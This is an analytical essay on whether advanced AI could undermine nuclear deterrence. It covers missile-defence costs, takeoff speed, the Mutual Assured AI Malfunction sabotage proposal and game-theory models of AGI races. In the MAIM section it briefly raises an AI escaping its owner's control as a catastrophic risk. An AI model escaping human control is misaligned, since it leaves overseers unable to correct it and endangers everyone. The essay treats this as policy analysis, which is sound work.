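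The fourth step depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so missile defence is a losing strategy. If the interceptor's price falls to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same, the defence wins easily.

But that is a hundredfold fall in cost, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, which only makes the two sides' costs equal. Interceptors also miss, and at today's success rate the leading state would need about four shots to be fairly sure of stopping one warhead.

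| Price of one interceptor | Cost of one shot at a $1 million missile | Cost of four shots | Cost of four shots at each of ten warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $400 million |
| $1 million (tenfold fall) | $1 million | $4 million | $40 million |
| $100,000 (hundredfold fall) | $100,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |

The last column is a little unfair, because a missile with ten warheads would cost more than $1 million. The leading state could also avoid the problem by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any warheads. Pimpale's 100,000 orbiting interceptors are meant to do this.

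Those interceptors would also be expensive, because each works only once and only against a nearby launch. Pimpale reckons that if stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, stopping ten fired from the same place takes 100,000. At roughly $200,000 per interceptor, including launch, each extra missile costs the leading state $2 billion. If the rival pays $50 million per missile and only one in ten survives the first strike, it spends $500 million per surviving missile, a quarter of what the leading state must spend to stop it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower estimate, of more than 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile and many times that for a modern one, whose engines burn out sooner.

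Missiles launched from widely separated places are much cheaper to stop, because the same constellation covers the whole globe. But a missile submarine usually carries more than ten missiles and can fire about one a minute. Pimpale would therefore add cheap ground-based interceptors and thinks it highly likely that they could handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. On these figures, AI doesn't reverse the cost-exchange ratio for orbital defence against salvos.

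### The evidence from company accounts

Pimpale examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that aerospace costs could fall so far. The companies devote 28 to 48 per cent of their spending to research and development, 21 to 22 per cent to administration, sales and legal work, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent to making and launching rockets.

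If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still have to pay the 31 or 51 per cent of their costs that goes on making and launching rockets, so their total costs would fall by a factor of about three or two. For a tenfold fall, they would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets by 68 or 80 per cent.

Pimpale replies that this last category includes plenty of white-collar work, and that the price of bought components also covers such work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its camera, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest is the cost of design and testing, spread over very few units. Pimpale expects even bigger savings in defence, because contractors pay extra for staff with security clearances and an AI would need to be cleared only once.

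This reply is reasonable, but it combines savings from AI with savings that don't depend on it. A company that sold 100,000 star trackers would spread its design costs over many units even without AI, and a lagging state with good factories could do the same. Pimpale's figures for ground-based interceptors have the same problem. One cost about $70 million in 2011, and Pimpale thinks an efficient company such as SpaceX could already make it for a quarter of that, or $17.5 million. AI would bring the price down to about $3 million. Better management therefore accounts for a fourfold fall in price, and AI for a further fall of roughly sixfold.

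Each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, which Pimpale doesn't expect AI to make much cheaper. With the silo included, the price per interceptor falls from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold reduction. If ten interceptors could share one installation that still cost $21 million, each would cost about $5 million. Pimpale suggests such sharing, and it might well work, but the additional saving would come from the layout of the base rather than from AI.

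Pimpale also cites a 2021 index by Edward Felten and co-authors that ranks industries by their exposure to AI. Aerospace manufacturing is in the 70th percentile, about level with real estate. This is weak support, because exposure measures how far AI's abilities overlap with the work people do, and is a poor guide to what a missile would cost once the industry adopted AI. Pimpale admits that the central uncertainty in the case for missile defence is whether the savings will materialise.

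### Factories, tests and training

Faster design shortens only the design stage of a project. Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, if a fraction *p* of a project goes *k* times faster, the whole project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of its original time. A ten-year weapons programme with six years of design and four of tests and construction would still take four years if design were instantaneous. Pimpale accepts this limit and expects that AI-assisted projects would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

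Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that organisations would also cause delays. Even if AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to build the factories and settle what Fearon calls "a thousand tiny policy decisions", many of which they would disagree about. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones, which would involve thousands more choices. Fearon suspects that AGI's greatest military benefits may go to the country that uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient. This is close to Pimpale's premise, but Fearon thinks success would depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

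These delays are a good reason to doubt that a state could go from an AI breakthrough to a disarming strike in a few months. They don't rule out Pimpale's schedule, which allows two to five years after a state gains a large enough lead. Organisations can also move quickly when governments are frightened enough. The Manhattan Project, for example, took about three years to produce an atomic bomb.

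The shield's schedule does look tight. Pimpale compares 10,000 interceptors with the number of Starlink internet satellites now in orbit, which SpaceX has added at about 1,400 a year since launches began in 2019. Putting up 100,000 interceptors in three to five years would mean launching 20,000 to 33,000 a year, or 14 to 23 times the Starlink rate. At about a tonne each, they would require 1,000 flights of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes. Pimpale concedes that consistent mass production depends on tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down, and that AI may not be able to supply it.

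### A century of progress in ten years

Pimpale's forecast is modest compared with that of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress, at the last century's pace, in less than a decade. This would be alarming for a country targeted by a rival's military planning, because a navy that needed five years to build a new submarine would launch it after fifty years' worth of improvement in sensors.

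Their estimate comes from a standard economic model in which technology improves at a rate proportional to *S*^λ × *A*^−β, where *S* is research effort and *A* is the current level of technology. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find.

- To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
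- To keep up that pace as ideas get harder, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, which is a factor of about 29 over the decade.
- Multiplying the two gives a rise of roughly 620-fold.

They estimate that AI's total research effort is already growing at least 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, it grows only fivefold a year once AI has matched human researchers. Even that rate multiplies research effort about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the model yields more than three hundred years of progress.

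The model covers only the thinking involved in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments, physical labour and equipment would slow research, and they expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than particle physics or drug development. In a footnote, they try a harsher assumption, that extra researchers soon have little useful left to do. The same ten-million-fold rise then makes progress only somewhat more than ten times faster, even if ideas don't get harder to find, and they write that the case "no longer seems clear".

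They answer that overall progress is an average, so it can continue even if some fields are slow. That may be true of technology as a whole, but a disarming strike requires sensors, interceptors, rockets and trained crews all at once, so the attacker has to wait for whichever takes longest. An attacker with a century of progress in software but only ten years of progress in shipbuilding could still be short of underwater drones.

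AI researchers disagreed about how fast such a takeoff would be. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so within thirty years. Even the 20 per cent chance is far too high for nuclear planners to ignore.

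### What a lagging state could do

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear arsenals mainly buy time, which is useful only to a state that can develop or deploy advanced AI. China would probably be safe because it has its own AI industry, and American doubts about a first strike would give it time to improve its forces, which would create new doubts. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI, so the post predicts that it will become economically obsolete and eventually collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even weaker than Russia.

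The Soviet example partly undermines this prediction. The Soviet Union collapsed, but Russia kept the arsenal, which still deters the United States. North Korea also deters the United States and South Korea, even though Winter-Levy estimates that their combined economy is a thousand times the size of North Korea's. A state can fall very far behind economically before its deterrent fails. The post is more convincing on the narrower point that an arsenal nobody updates will eventually become vulnerable to a rival that keeps improving.

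A lagging state could also build more weapons. Pimpale concedes that even a country without advanced AI could produce warheads and missiles in bulk, at some expense, and that this would work in the short term. The Soviet Union responded to American missile defence plans in this way. But Pimpale worries that in the longer term the leading state would have no reason to stop the arms race. Earlier arms races ended in treaties because both sides found them ruinously expensive, whereas AI would make this one cheaper for the leader every year.

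Raising the alert level is quicker because it needs no new technology, but it makes accidents more likely. Fearon also suggests nuclear weapons hidden in the oceans or in remote orbits.

As a last resort, a government could threaten to explode bombs designed to maximise fallout on its own soil, where no missile defence could stop them. Pimpale thinks enough of them might deter even a state with much better AI. But most of the fallout would land on the country that set them off, and the leading state could prepare for the rest. The population would also be unlikely to agree to live beside these bombs.

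Espionage would help the laggard catch up. After OpenAI's o1 model showed the value of letting an AI reason at length before answering, competitors, including China's DeepSeek, had similar models within a generation. Pimpale thinks insiders could pass on research secrets fairly easily, while trained models are harder to steal because their files are so large. A third method, distillation, trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models. Pimpale suspects that leaks largely explain why the leading laboratories are so close in capability, and that governments will tighten security once they see AI secrets as a military matter. The gap could then grow quite suddenly, especially if the leader's AI was also speeding up its own development.

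Stolen AI secrets would not give a lagging state factories or launch pads. This limit matters less if China is behind, because China, in Pimpale's judgment, has the stronger industrial base and would benefit from a slower race.

### How long would a lead have to last?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are sceptics, but Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence, and both think governments should prepare for one even if they consider it unlikely. Winter-Levy adds that even if the technical obstacles disappeared, the attacker would still have to test its systems, rewrite its doctrine and persuade its leaders to take the risk, which would cause a delay of unknowable length. Bureaucracy slows the defender too, so an attacker could temporarily outpace countermeasures even without a fast takeoff if the threatened government reacted slowly.

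None of these writers says how long the lead would need to be, but Pimpale's estimates allow a rough calculation. Let *L* be the lead in years, *B* the time the leader needs to turn its AI into working weapons, and *R* the time the rival needs to field countermeasures once it has equally good AI. The rival is ready after *L* + *R* years, so it is exposed only if *L* is greater than *B* − *R*.

Pimpale puts *B* at two to five years. If the rival needs one year for its countermeasures, the lead must exceed one to four years. A lead of seven months would not be enough. If the rival needs new submarines, which Pimpale thinks take at least five to seven years, it would be exposed even with a very small lead. And if a fast takeoff cut *B* to one year while *R* stayed at one year, a lead of six months would open a six-month window. (Decoys, road covers and extra patrols don't require better AI,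 so a government can start on those as soon as it notices the danger.)

Current measurements suggest that American models lead Chinese ones by well under a year, though estimates vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, and in October the state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent. Ahmed (2026) warned in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

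The newest comparison looks worse for China. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The Kimi model ranked fourth in the world until late October, when the company added real software engineering, scientific research and harder reasoning to its tests, and it now ranks twelfth. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new tests measure useful ability better and suspects that AI's growing role in improving itself is helping American companies pull ahead. Weapons development would need the kind of long, difficult work that the new tests include, so the revised index is probably more relevant to Pimpale's argument than the older figures of 3 per cent, although a gap in index points can't be converted into a lead in months.

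Converting scores into time is difficult. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores rise in jumps as companies release models, so the answer depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through them all. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that the best downloadable models have been 8 points, or four months, behind since January 2026. But at 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months. Either progress sped up in 2026 or the jumps between releases distort the estimate.

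Epoch AI describes the rise since 2024 as linear, and a fast takeoff would presumably make it accelerate. That would be a useful warning, but these indexes cover only released models, so a laboratory that kept its best system for its own research could build up a much longer lead before it appeared in any of them.

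## Would a state attack to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence?

A government that is losing an AI race can protect its nuclear forces, or it can try to stop the race by attacking the leader's AI programme. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers such a preventive attack the path to war most closely tied to the pursuit of AGI. Mueller adds that the leader might also attack to keep rivals from catching up.

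### The promise a rising state cannot make

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should prefer to divide the stakes without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes can't. A state whose power is growing may offer generous terms today, but nothing binds it to honour them once it is strong enough to demand more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if neither side misjudges anything.

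Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting a war, whether or not it won. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6, but next year with probability only 0.1.

1. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
2. If it waits, the rising state could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war next year, so it will leave the declining state at most 0.2 in any settlement.
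3. Both would do better with a permanent settlement that gave the declining state 0.55. The rising state would gladly agree to one now, and would tear it up next year.

In this model, the declining state attacks whenever its chance of winning is about to fall by more than both sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of the prize. That chance can't fall by more than 1, so if the attacker's losses would exceed the value of the whole prize, no shift in power can justify attacking. Nuclear powers are normally in this position with each other, which may be one reason the Soviet Union declined without starting a war.

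A state that expects a rival's decisive AI advantage to end its ability to retaliate has more at stake than in a dispute over a province, because everything it has would soon depend on the rival's goodwill. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A fast takeoff would increase the pressure to act, because a country that falls behind in one year rather than thirty has fewer chances to renegotiate before it has nothing left to bargain with.

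But a government that attacked now for fear of being subjugated in three years would risk its own cities, because its rival could still retaliate. The commitment problem therefore explains why a threatened state would want to stop the leader much better than it explains how the state could do so safely.

### Goldstein and Salib on a failing deterrent

The leader feels a similar pressure, according to Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. A country that alone had AGI might attack its rivals before they got AGI as well, because its advantage would be temporary. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, doubt that AGI could easily disable a nuclear arsenal. They still expect that if it seemed likely to, the threatened governments would take dangerous steps to keep their deterrents working:

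- The United States could let more people order a nuclear launch, so that killing the president would not delay retaliation.
- More countries could build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless officials send a coded signal at regular intervals to stop them.
- A weaker state could threaten to set off a stockpile hidden in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter.

The last threat may be weaker than it sounds, because nuclear winter would come mainly from the soot of burning cities, and bombs dropped on a remote place would burn much less. The other two would work, but they would raise the daily risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, even if the feared AI was never built.

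A government that expects its nuclear deterrent to fail soon has a reason to use it before then. Strategists call this the "use them or lose them" problem. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first". Goldstein and Salib do not say that a threatened state would fire its weapons before losing them, though that is a natural next step from their argument.

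An all-out nuclear attack would still be a terrible choice for that government, because it would bring near-certain destruction in order to avoid possible domination later. It makes sense only if the government's leaders think domination is almost inevitable and about as bad as nuclear war. A limited use of nuclear weapons, meant to frighten the leading state into stopping, seems more plausible and fits the logic of the nuclear auction.

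If deterrence survives, much less is at stake. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI would then win more proxy wars, which nuclear powers have generally fought without nuclear threats. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own territory. That would be a serious loss of influence, though hardly worth a nuclear war to prevent. Leaders are therefore more likely to want to attack if they think AI can break deterrence, and they may be wrong about that.

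### What governments did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Governments faced a similar choice when rivals were building their first nuclear weapons. They often considered preventive strikes but rarely carried them out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell contemplated preventive action against the Soviet Union while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, and that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In 1963 the Kennedy administration approached the Soviet Union about acting against the Chinese programme, without success. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack when Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked one in September 1964. China tested its first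 bomb the next month. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either.

| Year | Programme | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | China | The United States considered a strike and decided against it |
| 1969 | China, by then with a small arsenal | The Soviet Union raised the possibility and held back |
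| 1981 | Iraq | Israel bombed a reactor |
| 1994 | North Korea | The United States prepared for a strike, then negotiated a freeze |
| 2007 | Syria | Israel bombed a reactor |
| 2025 | Iran | Israel and the United States bombed several sites |

None of the states in the table that were attacked had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the sabotage of AI projects to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could destroy an American city in reply. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically analysed cases from 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a programme if they had already fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policies. Their study also concerned targets without nuclear weapons, so it provides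 little evidence about an attack on China or the United States.

The strikes did not always end the programme. After the 1981 strike, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. The freeze in North Korea lasted about eight years, and the country later built a bomb.

Someone who expects superintelligence soon could object that none of these programmes threatened to take away the attacker's deterrent. A Chinese bomb made China harder to coerce, but the United States could still deter it. The American plan for a national missile defence in the 1980s is a closer parallel, because Soviet leaders feared that it could weaken their ability to retaliate. They responded with diplomacy and plans for more missiles, and did not attack American laboratories. But they had many years to respond and good reasons to doubt that the defence would work, and a government facing a fast takeoff might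 have neither.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that fears both preventive war and inaction may look for a smaller step, such as sabotage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, states would deter any rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" by threatening to sabotage the project. They would begin with limited, covert measures and move to open attacks if the project continued. Rivals have reason to act because a successful project could let its owner dominate them, and an AI that escaped its owner's control could destroy everybody.

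MAIM is partly a recommendation and partly a description of the current situation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotaging a large AI project is fairly easy, so the great powers already live under this threat whether or not any of them has adopted it as a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centres are too big to hide, that most AI companies have "remarkably lax" security, and that a company that fixed this would fall behind its competitors. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed presenting the idea, more cautiously predicts that MAIM will "become the default regime" as governments recognise the danger.

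The op-ed's version is easier to defend. However vulnerable a government's data centres are, a threat deters it only if it knows about the threat and believes it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why neither the United States nor China had gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage the other's progress. Any threats or sabotage may have been secret. Mueller suggests another explanation: Chinese leaders may not want to stop American AI at all. They might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering, steal the results, and put them to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

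The name invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two arrangements work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| When the deterring state acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Visibility | Tests, silos and launches leave physical traces | Satellites can see a data centre but not what its computers are doing |
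| Red line | Fairly clear | Disputed |
| Attribution | Usually easy for a missile attack | Covert sabotage may stay anonymous |
| Time to respond | Submarines can wait for days | The threat expires if the project succeeds |
| What survives the attack | Enough weapons to retaliate | The researchers, their knowledge and probably copies of the AI |

### Seeing the line and drawing it

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on governments watching each other's progress and that its proponents underestimate how hard this is. British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles. Modern War Institute recalls that some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it. Superintelligence would leave no such trace, and even its makers might take a while to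 recognise it.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but gets them only if the threat is already credible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them in any case, so the process can start without inspections and add them later. This is a fair answer, but it means that the early years, when governments know least, would depend on espionage, and a wrong report could lead to an attack on a project that threatened nobody.

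The red line that Hendrycks suggests is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis raises several problems with it:

- It comes very late, so a rival that noticed it would have little time to act.
- Companies automate their research gradually, and at no single moment do they obviously cross the line.
- A company that trains a better programming model usually gets a better AI researcher as well, even if it wasn't trying to.
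- Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it a good deal after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. The example is a good one, but a state gives up almost nothing by staying well away from that line, since it only has to leave the grid alone. An AI company approaches the proposed line by improving its ordinary products, and it would lose a lot of money by stopping a safe distance away.

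### Attribution and speed

Mueller points out that threats of retaliation don't easily deter a state that is confident it can hide its role in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a company or government that expects sabotage has a reason for restraint no matter who the saboteur is. That is true of the threat of sabotage, but they say elsewhere that early, limited attacks would also communicate "rising discomfort" and show a willingness to go further. A government that attacks anonymously can't expect the other side to know what would satisfy it. It may have to choose between secrecy, which lowers the risk of retaliation, and a clear signal.

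Timing may be a bigger difference from MAD. A threat to retaliate deters just as well if a submarine commander carries it out a week after the attack, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND restates objections that he, Iskander Rehman and Mueller had published earlier, and notes that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. The threat is weakest when the deterring state most needs it, and that state may decide to act early, on poor evidence, rather than risk being late.

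Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave plenty of time to act. Abecassis thinks the takeoff could be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. If it takes years, however, the rival might also have time to catch up on its own, and would then have less reason to attack. MAIM therefore fits best with a takeoff that is fast enough to alarm governments but still leaves them time to interrupt it.

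### Delay and the risk of war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised an objection that applies even if the sabotage works. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or continues and is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Under MAD, by contrast, a state that refrains from attacking keeps its cities.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would destroy the project, since developers could rebuild or return to an earlier version of their model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises, *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Rising*, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects, which slowed both down without stopping either. These results depend on how players behave in a game and what its designers think sabotage can do, so they are weak evidence about real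 data centres. But they show how two governments could end up carrying out threats meant to deter each other.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. The threat would force an ambitious state to spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest research, and a state that refused every request to negotiate would reveal its intentions. A delay could also matter more than Abecassis allows. If a state leads by seven months and sabotage delays it by six, most of its lead is gone, and the rival may have time to protect its own nuclear forces. But if sabotage delays both sides by six months, the lead is the same and relations are much worse.

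To do more than delay a rival's project, the attackers might have to hit more targets or threaten things unrelated to AI. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis writes that wider threats would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial, which makes the project fail, into deterrence by punishment, which carries a much higher risk of war.

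Rehman and co-authors called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one being coercive. They also describe MAIM as preemption, but in the usual terms it is prevention, because training an AI is not an imminent attack. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. They may be right, but a government that acted before norms changed would look like the aggressor to most of the world.

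Hendrycks and Khoja's most persuasive reply is that many of these dangers come from the race itself. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They present escalation ladders, dialogue and inspections as ways to make those attacks less likely. This defends their practical suggestions quite well, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage adds anything useful to them, and the threat is what Mazarr considers destabilising.

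### A formula for a first strike

Economists and game theorists have tried to make the incentives exact. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares a nuclear first strike with the decision to deploy AGI before a rival does. For the nuclear case, let *p* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of mounting it. Tan assumes that a state that waits is safe, because its enemy is also deterred, and gives waiting a value of zero. The strike breaks even when

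*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* = 0,

so the state attacks only if *V* is greater than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must be worth at least 102 if the strike has an even chance of success (*p* = 0.5). The threshold drops to about 12 at *p* = 0.9 and about 2 at *p* = 0.99. If the enemy has a secure second strike and *p* is 0.01, the threshold is 10,000. In this model, retaliation deters less as the attacker becomes more confident of success.

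For AGI, Tan uses the same letters for different things. Now *p* is the chance that the first AGI is safe, and *D* is the damage from one that isn't. That damage falls on both states, whichever of them built the AGI. The leader pays *I* and gets most of *V* if all goes well, while the follower gets a share *S*:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A state choosing between leading and following compares these two lines. The *D* term is the same in both, so it cancels, and the state deploys if *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*). The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which states deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss from doing so.

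| *p* | Nuclear first strike | Deploying AGI in a race (*S* = 0) | Deploying AGI if both states' losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 | 202 |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 23.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.01 | 3.03 |

At *p* = 0.5, a racing state deploys AGI for a prize worth 2, even though the prize would have to be worth 102 to offset the state's own expected losses and 202 to offset everyone's.

Tan leaves the threat of nuclear retaliation out of the race by setting *S* at about zero, on the grounds that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, including the military one. But the winner would not have that dominance over a loser that could still destroy its cities. Tan therefore assumes what Fearon and other sceptics dispute, so the result is not evidence that AGI would end deterrence. If the loser kept its arsenal, its independence and 40 per cent of the prize, the threshold at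 *p* = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 10.

*D* cancels for a different reason, and would cancel even if *S* were larger. Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy AGI anyway. If waiting meant that nobody deployed it, waiting would be worth zero, as in the nuclear case, and with *S* = 0 the two thresholds would be identical. Much of the contrast between AGI and nuclear weapons therefore depends on whether a state thinks its rival would copy its restraint.

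States in Tan's model cannot attack each other. But at *p* = 0.5, a state left behind with no share of the prize expects to lose 50, so it would gain from any attack that reliably stopped the race and left it with a smaller loss. The assumptions that make states race therefore also give the loser a motive for preventive attack. Tan expects better monitoring to calm both sides while AGI is far off, but to set off a sprint when one of them learns that the other is close.

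### When sabotage is the equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), includes sabotage from the start and models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a simple example with invented numbers, each state gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Whatever the other state does, each gains 1 point by choosing sabotage, so both end up with 1 although both could have had 3.

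Mutual sabotage is also the equilibrium in Root's game, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. This resembles MAIM, but the states in Root's game actually carry out the sabotage, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of it will be enough. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish a cheat in the next round. Punishment would fail if one side's breakthrough could end the game.

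Root finds more hope in shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation. Tan cites a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found in 2025 that restraint can be stable if the expected cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. This seems to contradict Tan's own conclusion that the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter, but the invented numbers above show how both can be right. Suppose that any outcome except mutual cooperation also brings an expected loss of 2 to each state:

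| | The rival cooperates | The rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −2 |
| Sabotage | 2 | −1 |

If the rival cooperates, cooperating is now better, by 3 to 2. If the rival sabotages, the state loses 2 whatever it does, so sabotage is still better by 1. Tan analyses a race already under way, which corresponds to the right-hand column, while Abraham and co-authors consider states that haven't started racing. The prospect of a shared catastrophe can therefore keep two states out of a race if each trusts the other to stay out, but it won't stop a race that has begun.

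### Mueller's three strategies

Even a state with a strong motive to attack can be deterred, and Mueller's chapter is mostly about how. A rough formula shows which quantities each method of deterrence has to change. Let *a* be the chance that the rival's AI project would lead to domination, *H* the harm that domination would do, *e* the chance that an attack would prevent it, *n* the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war, and *C* the damage from that war. Ignoring smaller drawbacks, an attack looks worthwhile if *a* × *e* × *H* is greater than *n* × *C*.

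If leaders think domination would be as bad as nuclear war, *H* and *C* cancel. A state that puts *a* at 20 per cent and *e* at 50 per cent would then accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. If it puts *a* at 1 per cent and *e* still at 50 per cent, it would accept a risk of only up to 0.5 per cent.

Denial, which Mueller calls "protect and preempt", reduces *e* by making an attack likely to fail. A country can defend its AI facilities, conceal them or spread the work over many sites, including some in allied countries. These measures mostly don't threaten anyone, but they cost money immediately, slow down the AI work, and may achieve little if one weak point remains. Even an attack with a small chance of success can be tempting if the attacker has almost nothing to lose by trying. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,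 2026) later set out a wider American strategy based on resilience.

Punishment, or "threaten and respond", deters an attack by threatening retaliation. American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably already deter any attack large enough to cripple the other's AI industry, but a nuclear threat isn't believable against attacks below some unknown threshold. Threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's AI sector may not work either. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI sector to destroy its rival's stronger one. A precise red line makes a threat more credible, but the adversary then knows how far it can safely go.

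The third strategy, "reassure and reward", makes the status quo more tolerable, mainly by reducing *H*. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in an AI race could feel as desperate as Japan's did in 1941. The United States could offer to share technology, open its projects to inspection, or even leave them vulnerable to attack, as MAIM requires. But leaving them vulnerable would rule out protecting them as well as possible. Private companies also own most American AI, and they may not agree to stay vulnerable to reassure China.

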